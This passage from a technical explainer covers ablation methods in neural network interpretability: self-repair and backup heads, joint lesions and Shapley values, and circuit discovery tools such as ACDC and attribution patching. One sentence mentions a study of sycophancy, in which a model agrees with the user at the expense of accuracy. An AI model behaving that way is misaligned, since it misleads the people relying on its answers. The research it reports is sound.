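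*Conditional Co-Ablation* later measured the backups' response. Removing the three name movers lowered the gap from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the backups' direct contribution to it from 0.57 to 1.68. When the experimenters held the backups at their original outputs, the gap fell by a further 0.57, so the response protected the answer. The backups were already contributing before the ablation, so the name "backup" is slightly misleading.

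### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in whole attention layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways:

- The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed.
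- The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets all later layers recompute. This is the ordinary ablation effect.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The team had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation might also disrupt later layers. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 began to contribute much more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

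The ablation also changed some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer and now lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the team removed attention layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from the MLP blocks. The model kept its answer because later layers reduced the logit less, not because another layer had taken over the removed layer's function.

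### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text:

*self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect*

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Replacing its output with one from an unrelated text usually brings this direct effect close to zero, a change of about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so other changes in the model have made up for 60% of the head's direct contribution. A negative value would mean that removing the head also reduced how much later components add to the logit.

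They resampled each of Pythia-1B's heads in turn on one million tokens of the model's training text and averaged the results. For many heads, the logit dropped, but by clearly less than the head's direct effect, so repair was common but incomplete. Other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B, showed the same pattern, mostly in their later layers.

Repair varies widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of removing the head. Repair sometimes exceeded the direct effect, so the prediction improved without the head. An average repair of 60% could mean 60% on every token, or none on half of the tokens and 120% on the rest. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism could explain such variable results.

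### Rescaling what remains

Some repair occurs even when no attention heads or MLP blocks come after the removed head. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. The output of a head that supports the right answer usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector. Removing that output therefore shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the contributions of all the remaining components get larger.

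Let *S* be the divisor before the ablation and *S′* the divisor after it. If no later component responds, then

*change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect*

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S/S′* is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale repairs 0.19 of the loss.

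Rescaling does much less to protect the model's choice between similar tokens, because it raises their logits too. If a rival token has a logit of 8 and the head does not affect it, the rival rises to 8.16 while the correct token falls from 10 to 9.69, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.53. Without rescaling, the gap would be 1.5, so rescaling restores only 0.03 of the 0.5 lost.

Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this step. They calculated the figure as a share of each head's direct effect rather than of the repair, and they set values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100%. They recommend treating it as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

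The replacement method also affects how much rescaling occurs. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank 91% of the time under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and always under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same model could raise the logit of the correct token, even though that head had supported it.

### Less opposition from later components

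Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Together they add 0.3. Removing the first component also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

Researchers found that when an attention head is removed, a few neurons often account for much of the compensation. The last MLP block of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but in over 40% of the cases they examined, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect. The neurons involved varied from one text to another. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes partly cancelled out.

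Attention heads can also make an answer less likely. In 2023, Callum McDougall and colleagues described *copy suppression*, in which a head attends to an earlier occurrence of the word the model is about to predict and lowers that word's logit. If an experimenter removes the heads that promote the right name, the suppressing heads attend about equally to both names, so they no longer suppress the right one more than the other.

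Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how GPT-2 XL compensates for removed heads on indirect object identification. When they zeroed the ten heads that contributed most to the right name, other changes in the model restored 97% of the lost gap between the names. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 32 percentage points, other heads and MLP blocks for 51, and normalisation for 14.

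They then compared six Pythia models, removing from each model heads with a combined direct contribution of about 0.8. To test whether the responses mattered, they held the outputs of the main backup heads at their original values, then did the same for the copy-suppressing heads as well.

| Model size (parameters) | Contribution removed | Drop in gap | Drop with backups held | Drop with backups and suppressors held |
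|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

A negative drop means that the gap grew. The three smaller models repaired all of the damage or slightly more, while the three larger ones repaired less than half. One reason is that suppressing heads normally lower the gap by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest model has more suppression to lose when a part is ablated.

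The results come from one type of sentence and one trained model of each size. The team also replaced the heads with zeros, so spoofing may account for some of the drop. Holding components fixed creates another difficulty, because keeping a head at its old output also changes what later components receive. When both groups were held fixed in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, its gap fell by twice the contribution removed, so repair alone cannot explain the difference between the columns.

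### Reaction or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that appear to compensate for an ablation respond to the removed signal in the same way whether or not anyone intervenes, and that the ablation only changes how much of that signal they receive. They therefore disagree with the suggestion, in the term "self-repair", that the network reacts to damage.

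An ablation compares two states, with and without the component, so it cannot distinguish a steady response from one that switches on after a loss. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value and set these neurons to chosen points between their values for the two. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value for the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much a later unit supported the right answer:

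*contribution = baseline + slope × dose*

Suppose a unit has a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3. At a dose of 1 it contributes −2, which counts against the right answer. At 0 it contributes 1, and at −1 it contributes 4. An experimenter who tested only doses of 1 and 0 might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the same linear rule describes the unit at every dose.

Of the 81 later units the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested on indirect object identification followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

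This is good evidence against an abrupt switch in these units, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well. They selected units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", and most of the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This does not contradict the earlier 30%, because removing a head shortens the final vector, while replacing a neuron's value with another normal one may not.

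On their account, zero, mean and resample ablation each correspond to a different dose, and the dose varies from prompt to prompt. Two experimenters who remove the same component by different methods may therefore measure different amounts of self-repair.

### Why models do this

Nobody removes heads from a language model in ordinary use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce backups. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, because it favors networks that still work without some of their parts. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required. It could still strengthen self-repair in models trained with it. McGrath and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that training updates might occasionally break a component by accident, which would have a similar effect to dropout.

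Rushing and Nanda discuss a different possibility, the *iterative inference* hypothesis. It holds that the current state is a rough guess at the answer, which each layer improves. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it also removes the signal that triggers them. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal remains and triggers a later one.

Some evidence supports this. When the input that the name movers normally receive goes to the backup heads instead, the backups start moving names. In GPT-2 Medium, adding one head's output back into its own input made the head contribute less, as if the job were already done. But models do not seem to compensate for removed induction heads, and some tasks depend on a chain of different heads that later layers could not easily repeat.

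Self-repair may also be a by-product of mechanisms that serve other purposes. Normalisation keeps the network's activity within a workable range, and its effect on ablations is incidental. Copy suppression may correct overconfidence. Gupta and colleagues found that in the four smaller Pythia models, the gap between the two names was larger partway through the network than at the end, as if later layers were reducing an excess, but in the two largest models the gap peaked at the end. Across stages of training, the excess and the suppression broadly rose and fell together. This is consistent with suppression correcting overconfidence, but the team did not test whether changing either one would change the other.

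### What to hold fixed

An experimenter can separate these effects by holding parts of the network at the values they had before the ablation. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the head's direct effect was 0.5 and repair was 0.3. Suppose normalisation supplied 0.1 of the repair, later components supplied 0.2, and the two add up.

| Held at original values | Drop in logit | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|
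| Nothing | 0.2 | total effect, after all compensation |
| Normalisation | 0.3 | direct effect and the response of later components |
| Later components | 0.4 | direct effect and rescaling |
| Both | 0.5 | direct effect alone |

The first row measures how much worse the model would be without the head, which is what an engineer would want to know. The last row shows what the head itself added to the answer in the intact model. Reporting both reveals compensation that neither number would show alone. Holding normalisation fixed also shows whether a supposed backup responds for some reason other than a change in normalisation. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held it fixed, the known backup heads kept about 80% of the importance they had gained from the removal of the name movers.

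The direct effect alone can be just as misleading as the total effect. Wang and colleagues found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Holding all later components fixed would hide this effect. They instead used *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only where it feeds into chosen later components. When they replaced the four heads' output to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the repeated name.

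A component can have a large direct effect but no total effect for two reasons, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a simple model. Suppose the component adds 5 to a logit. In one case, a later part always cancels whatever the component adds, so the final contribution is 0 with or without the component. In the other, a later part supplies 5 only when the component's output is missing, so the final contribution is 5 either way. The component's direct and total effects are the same in both cases, but its signal reaches the output of the intact network only in the second. Measuring the later part's contribution before and after the ablation distinguishes the two cases.

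### Recovery through retraining

Self-repair disappears as soon as the experimenter restores the missing component, because the weights have not changed. Recovery through retraining is more like an animal relearning a task after a lesion, because retraining changes the weights.

When Meyes and colleagues retrained the damaged image network VGG-19, they kept the layers before the damage fixed, so only later layers could adapt. In one experiment they removed a random quarter of a layer's filters, retrained the network for at least five passes through the training images, and repeated the cycle. Each draw could include filters already removed, so removing 80% of them would take about six cycles (1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.82). Because the network was retrained after each smaller loss, its recovery does not show that it could have recovered as well from losing 80% at once.

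Further training can also change self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on indirect object identification and tracked self-repair for one name mover head. Repair increased steadily with training until its pattern changed abruptly. The result is preliminary and concerns a single head, but it means a retrained network may compensate for a later ablation differently from the original network.

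## Removing several parts at once

When one part of a system can do another's work, an experimenter has to disable both to find out what either contributes. Two systems might each have two parts, A and B. The first can do its task with either part, as a radio can run on mains power or batteries. The second needs both parts, as a torch needs a battery and a bulb.

| | Either part is enough | The task needs both |
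|---|---|---|
| Score with both parts | 1 | 1 |
| Score with A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Score with B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of removing A, plus cost of removing B | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 |

The drops in performance from removing each part alone add up to less than the drop from removing both in the first system, and to more in the second. The sum equals the drop from removing both only if the parts contribute independently, for example if each adds 0.5 whether or not the other is there.

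Removing either of two parts alone may do no harm because both are idle or because each can back up the other. Removing both does harm only in the second case, where at least one has to stay. Researchers use "redundant" for both idle parts and backups. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, calls attention heads redundant because models keep working after losing most of them. If a model can lose a whole group of heads together without harm, it did not need those heads for the test.

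### Eye movements in monkeys

Monkeys shift their gaze with quick eye movements called saccades. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, on the roof of the midbrain, both help produce saccades by sending signals to the brainstem circuits that generate the movement. In *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements*, Schiller, True and Conway (1979) reported that disrupting either pathway alone caused only subtle deficits, while disrupting both abolished control of saccades.

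MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes a test in which monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board. Removing either the superior colliculus or the frontal eye fields from both sides of the brain had a fairly small effect. But monkeys that had completely lost both areas made almost no eye movements toward the apple. They still picked out the pieces and ate them, so a lack of interest cannot explain the deficit.

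The rest of the brain could replace the frontal eye field for looking at a piece of apple, as it would in a system where either part is enough, but not for a harder task. In *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions*, Schiller and Chou (1998) trained monkeys to look at two or more targets that appeared at slightly different times. Losing the frontal eye field alone left the monkeys with large, long-lasting deficits in the speed and order of their eye movements.

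Permanent lesions show what the remaining area can do once the brain has had time to adjust. To find out what it can do immediately, Hanes et al. (2001), in *Interaction of the Frontal Eye Field and Superior Colliculus for Saccade Generation*, temporarily inactivated part of the colliculus and electrically stimulated the frontal eye field, which normally triggers a saccade. If the frontal eye field had a good enough route of its own to the brainstem, the eyes should still have moved normally. Instead, no saccade occurred when the stimulated and inactivated sites controlled nearly the same movement, and the saccade went in the wrong direction when they controlled different movements.

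Hanes and colleagues concluded that the direct route cannot produce accurate saccades by itself in a normal monkey, and that recovery after a permanent lesion depends on plasticity. *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model* cites an experiment consistent with this, in which large injections of muscimol into the colliculus on both sides immediately stopped monkeys from making saccades to things they saw. So the frontal eye field can largely make up for the loss of the colliculus, but not immediately. An off-target effect on the brainstem circuits could also contribute to the immediate loss of saccades.

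Experimenters can also combine lesions to test whether a behaviour depends on communication between two areas. In the crossed-lesion technique, which Bell and Bultitude describe, a surgeon removes area A from one hemisphere and area B from the other. The animal usually shows little or no deficit, because the surviving A and B can still communicate across the brain. The surgeon then cuts the connections between the hemispheres. If the behaviour now fails, it depended on communication between A and B, provided that cutting those connections in an otherwise intact animal does not impair it.

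### The Shapley value

With many parts, an experimenter may want a single number for each part that takes account of all these combinations. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly, provides one. Start with no parts, add them one at a time, and credit each part with the change in the score when it enters. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

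*Shapley value of A = average over all orders of (score with A and the parts before it − score with only the parts before it)*

Two parts have only two orders.

| System | Credit if A enters first | Credit if B enters first | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | A 1, B 0 | A 0, B 1 | A ½, B ½ |
| The task needs both | A 0, B 1 | A 1, B 0 | A ½, B ½ |

The values always add up to the difference between the intact system and one with no parts, so they avoid the miscounting of single removals. But they are the same for both systems, although the systems work in opposite ways. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, describe an interaction term that separates them:

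*interaction = contribution of A and B together − contribution of A without B − contribution of B without A*

If either part alone is enough for the task, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the task needs both parts, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. Parts that contribute independently have an interaction of 0. In a larger system, each of the three contributions is a Shapley value, averaged over the possible states of all the other parts.

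### Worms and stroke patients

In *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004), Alon Keinan and colleagues turned this into multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, a method for analyzing lesion data. They tried it on a model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and on data from experiments that cooled parts of cats' brains.

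Kaufman and colleagues applied the method to the worm *C. elegans*, which finds food by following chemicals. Earlier experimenters had used a laser to kill different combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons. They had tested only 31 of the 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, so the team used a statistical model to predict the other 225. The model explained 65–80% of the variation in measurements not used to fit it, depending on the chemical.

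One pair, ASE, contributed most for all four chemicals, which agrees with the original experimenters' conclusion. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, so on average a worm without it would find the chemical more successfully. This fits other experiments that had linked ASH to avoiding toxic chemicals. For three of the chemicals, the interaction between the two pairs was negative, meaning that each contributed less when the other was present. This is apparently because they support opposite behaviours, so the negative interaction doesn't make them backups for each other. The results for most of the combinations behind these values were predicted, though Kaufman and colleagues argue that errors in individual predictions tend to cancel out in the average.

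Researchers have also used the method on stroke patients. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* divided the brain into 11 bundles of fibres and "the rest" to study neglect. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* used 150 areas and "the rest" to study movement. Those 151 parts can be damaged in 2¹⁵¹ combinations. Any group of patients has only a minute fraction of these, so researchers have to estimate how patients with the missing combinations would perform.

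### A network that plays Space Invaders

Experimenters can choose which combinations of parts to remove from an artificial network. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used a network of 19 neurons as a model brain. It played the arcade game Space Invaders and scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human player.

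Removing neuron 0 hardly changed the score, but removing only its connection to itself, one of its 11 connections, did more damage than removing any other connection in the network. When Fakhar and Hilgetag computed Shapley values from combined lesions, neuron 0 ranked first.

Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input neuron −4 excites it, and a connection from neuron 0 to itself inhibits it. Removing only the self-connection makes neuron 0 so active that it overrides the other actions, and the player freezes. Also removing the connection from neuron −4 takes away the excitation, and the network plays normally again. Removing neuron 0 itself deletes both connections, so it does no harm.

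Neuroscientists call a similar reversal in animals the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion restores a behaviour that the first one disrupted. In a simplified version of the network, suppose the score is 0 when only the self-connection is missing and 1 in every other case. The self-connection then has a Shapley value of ½ and the input connection −½. Their interaction is +1, the same as in the torch, where removing both parts stops it from working. The four scores for a pair of parts (both, A alone, B alone, neither) are therefore more informative than the interaction term.

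The single lesions that most changed the correlations between neurons' activity also tended to lower the score most, which seemed to support the misleading single-lesion results. The Shapley values, however, showed no such relation to the changes in correlations. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give a biased ranking. Still, the single lesion of neuron 0 correctly showed that the intact network can do without that neuron. The Shapley value instead averages the effect of removing a neuron over many networks that have already lost other parts.

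In 2020, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou computed Shapley values for the filters of Inception-v3, a much larger image-recognition network. Removing just the 30 filters with the highest values almost destroyed its accuracy on ImageNet.

### The cost of testing combinations

An exact Shapley value requires the score of every subset of parts. A system of *n* parts has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 524,288 for the 19 neurons and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. For large networks, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006) developed versions of the method that don't need every subset's score.

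As a shortcut, experimenters usually sample random orders, adding the parts one by one in each order and recording each change in the score. One pass through *n* parts gives one estimate for every part, so 1,000 orders of 19 neurons need about 19,000 tests. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the two-part systems, each credit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders and about 0.016 after 1,000. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders for single parts but only 100 for pairs of connections, because pairs take more computation. They also chose the cut-off for a strong interaction arbitrarily, so their count of Sprague-like pairs is uncertain.

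Another approach fixes the share of parts that each test removes. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that single-head ablations were a poor guide to how image information reaches the text, because many heads carry it. The experimenters instead removed 75% of the heads at a time and estimated each head's contribution from the results. They also tried shares from 12.5% to 87.5%. With shares above 50%, fewer top-ranked heads could account for the model's behaviour as well as a larger set did with lower shares.

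The two-part systems suggest why the share of parts removed matters. If either part is enough for the task, A makes a difference only when B is gone, which happens in 12.5% of tests at the lowest share and 75% at the chosen share. If the task needs both, A makes a difference only when B is present, so the figures become 87.5% and 25%. Removing many parts is therefore better for exposing backups than for finding parts that work in a chain. The Shapley value gives every share equal weight, so it is ½ in both systems.

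### Joint ablation in recent models

Apparent redundancy varies widely between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, when the image conflicts with what the model has learned, as with a blue strawberry. Some heads promote the answer from learned knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 of these heads changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases no single head's removal would have changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

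These figures don't show that the heads back each other up. Suppose the learned answer leads by 2 logits and four heads each contribute 1 logit to its lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays the same, but removing all four changes it. The heads look redundant if we only count changed answers, even though their joint effect in logits is exactly the sum of their single effects. Single removals in the experiment did shrink the lead, by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so adding up these separate effects might explain much of the result.

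Ablating only the strongest induction heads can leave most of a model's ability to use repetition intact. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much models gain from seeing a random passage repeated. Replacing the five strongest induction heads with their means destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this gain, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a community of 443 connected heads destroyed 97.1% of the gain, while ablating 443 of the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%. Ablating a control group matched by layer destroyed 90.5%, but half of its heads belonged to the community, so this result is weak evidence of which heads matter.

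In four models, the damage from removing the five attention heads plus the damage from removing the rest of their community was well over the damage from removing the whole community at once. *The Communication Map* describes this as overlap. The relationship is closer to dependence than to backup, because removing one group leaves the other with less to contribute.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which examines medical language models, can cause the same confusion. It subtracts the sum of the single effects from the joint effect and calls a negative result redundancy. For a two-part system, this reverses the sign of the interaction term, so the radio gives 1 − 0 = +1 and the torch gives 1 − 2 = −1. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, removing selected attention heads and MLP neurons together had an effect 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. This could mean the two groups work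 in a chain, and it is not evidence that either can replace the other. No one has yet repeated the measurement, and the interactions in the other models were too small to interpret.

### Choosing which parts to test together

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, so experimenters usually have to choose which combinations to test. They can start with the heads that have the largest effects when ablated individually. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) did this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It ablated pairs of heads, then the top six and the top ten together, and compared each joint effect with the sum of the single effects. Ranking by single effects works for parts that form a chain, but it would rank both of the radio's power supplies last, because the radio still works when either one is removed alone.

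A better way to find backups is to start with a head that has a large direct effect but little total effect, since self-repair may be hiding its contribution. The experimenter removes that head and tests each of the other 143 in the damaged model. A head that matters much more there than in the intact model is a good candidate for a backup. Anatomy can also suggest pairs to remove. The frontal eye field and the colliculus were an obvious choice because both send signals to the same brainstem circuits.

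Without such leads, an experimenter can remove a large group of parts and, if the damage is serious, split the group and test each half. Sometimes removing either half alone does no harm, because each contains a backup for the other. The experimenter can then keep one half disabled and remove parts of the other until the behaviour fails. If removing the whole group does no harm, it probably contains nothing the task needs, but two of its parts may cancel each other, as the two connections to neuron 0 did.

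## Testing a proposed circuit by removing everything else

To test whether a few parts of a network are sufficient for a behaviour, an experimenter reverses the usual ablation by keeping those parts and disabling the rest. Interpretability researchers call such a set of parts and their connections a *circuit*.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI). The heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", this takes three steps:

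1. At the second "Mary", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "Mary" and signal its position. Induction heads send the same signal by another route. *Previous token heads* have already copied information about the first "Mary" to the next word, "and", and the induction heads attend to that word.
2. At the last position, four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) read this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from the first "Mary".
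3. The three name movers therefore attend mostly to "John" and raise its logit.

The other ten heads are the eight backups and two *negative name movers*, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to.

To test the circuit, the team kept each head's output only at the positions where they thought it contributed, about 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They replaced every other head output with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names. They didn't use sentences that repeat a name, because the mean would still contain the information that some name occurs twice. They also averaged only over sentences built from the same template, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

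With only the circuit's 26 heads working, the gap between the two names' logits was 3.10, or 87% of the intact model's 3.56. But the heads were nearly sufficient only because the team left all the MLP blocks in place. When they removed every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for a good circuit. Let *F* be the average gap between the two names, *M* the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *K* any set of components from the circuit.

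- *Faithfulness*: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |*F(M)* − *F(C)*| is small.
- *Completeness*: the two still perform alike after the same damage, so |*F(C without K)* − *F(M without K)*| is small for every *K*.
- *Minimality*: every component matters in some condition. For each component *v* there is a *K* for which |*F(C without K and v)* − *F(C without K)*| is large.

Suppose a radio can run on either mains power or batteries. A circuit that includes only the mains supply is faithful, because the music plays, but it is incomplete, because it goes silent if the mains fails, while the whole radio switches to batteries. A circuit with both supplies is complete. It is also minimal, since each supply is needed when the other is removed.

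A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team could not test completeness on all of them. Removing random subsets, or a whole group such as the name movers, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But when the team chose components one at a time to maximize the difference between the circuit and the model, that difference reached 3.09, nearly the size of the intact model's gap. The circuit therefore fails the strictest version of the completeness test, and the team could not explain most of the subsets that caused the failure.

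A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the model's gap, while the full circuit came within 0.46. If the team had measured only faithfulness, they would have preferred the smaller circuit. But removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that it was much less complete, and so a worse explanation.

All the components passed the minimality test, but some changed the gap by only about 1% of its original size. The test was easy to pass because the team could choose whichever *K* made a component look most important.

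Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction they could test without ablating anything. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned the right name again raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. A similar sentence about the other person lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

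### Components and connections

Components read from the residual stream, so each has a connection to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. An experimenter can ablate one connection by changing what a single later component receives:

*input to a component = sum of earlier outputs over kept connections + sum of corrupted outputs over ablated connections*

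A corrupted output is the one that counterfactual ablation inserts, taken from a matched (corrupted) prompt.

Suppose component A outputs 5 on the normal prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Components B and C are also in the circuit, but the circuit includes only the connection from A to B. If the experimenter ablates whole components outside the circuit, A stays intact, so B and C both receive 5. If the experimenter ablates connections outside the circuit, B receives 5 and C receives 1. Only the second experiment tests the claim that C doesn't need input from A.

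An experimenter can also do the reverse, running the model on the corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's normal activity. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that information can then reach the output through connections outside the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that restoration finds only the last part of a chain of components, while ablation finds every part. If A feeds B and B produces the answer, restoring B alone brings the answer back, so A seems irrelevant.

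### Automated search

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, working backwards from the output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this kind of search with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the whole network and choose a threshold.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input, one component at a time.
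3. Ablate one of the connections into the current component, using its value on a corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how much further the predictions move from the intact model's, as a KL divergence.
5. If the increase is below the threshold, leave the connection ablated for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
6. Repeat until every connection has had its turn.

ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's connections for the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. All 68 belonged to a circuit that researchers had already found by hand.

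Because ACDC tests each connection after earlier removals, the circuit it finds can depend on the order of testing. In the radio, it would discard whichever power supply it tested first and keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the result in one experiment. Small losses can also add up: with a threshold of 0.01, a hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.009 raise it by 0.9 in total.

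The search tends to miss components that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues used the gap between the names as their measure, ACDC did not recover the negative name movers, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

### Estimating ablations from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects of all the ablations together from the slope (gradient) of the score:

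*estimated effect = (corrupted activation − normal activation) · slope of the score at the normal activation*

Attribution patching needs one run on the normal prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass, which calculates the slope for every activation. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to connections and kept those with the largest estimates. This method is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

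The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly with the activation. Suppose instead that the score equals the activation up to 5 and stays at 5 above that. Replacing the normal activation of 10 with the corrupted value of 0 lowers the score by 5, but the slope at 10 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the slope over several blends of the two inputs:

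*EAP-IG estimate = (corrupted activation − normal activation) · average slope over m blends*

With five blends, the activation in the example might be 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the estimated effect is −10 × 0.4 = −4, much closer to the true −5. Blending also allows KL divergence to be used as the score. Plain EAP cannot rank connections with this score because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero in the intact model, so its slope there is zero for every connection.

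Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with real ablations in a small model that completes documentation for computer code. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. EAP still recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, perhaps because a rough estimate is often enough to separate important connections from the rest.

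A circuit that resembles a known one may still not work. On subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits for GPT-2 small were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP had scored the connection from the token vectors to the first MLP block too low, while the other methods ranked it highly. On IOI, EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by real ablations quickly passed 80%. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the slope changes.

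### How the verdict depends on the ablation

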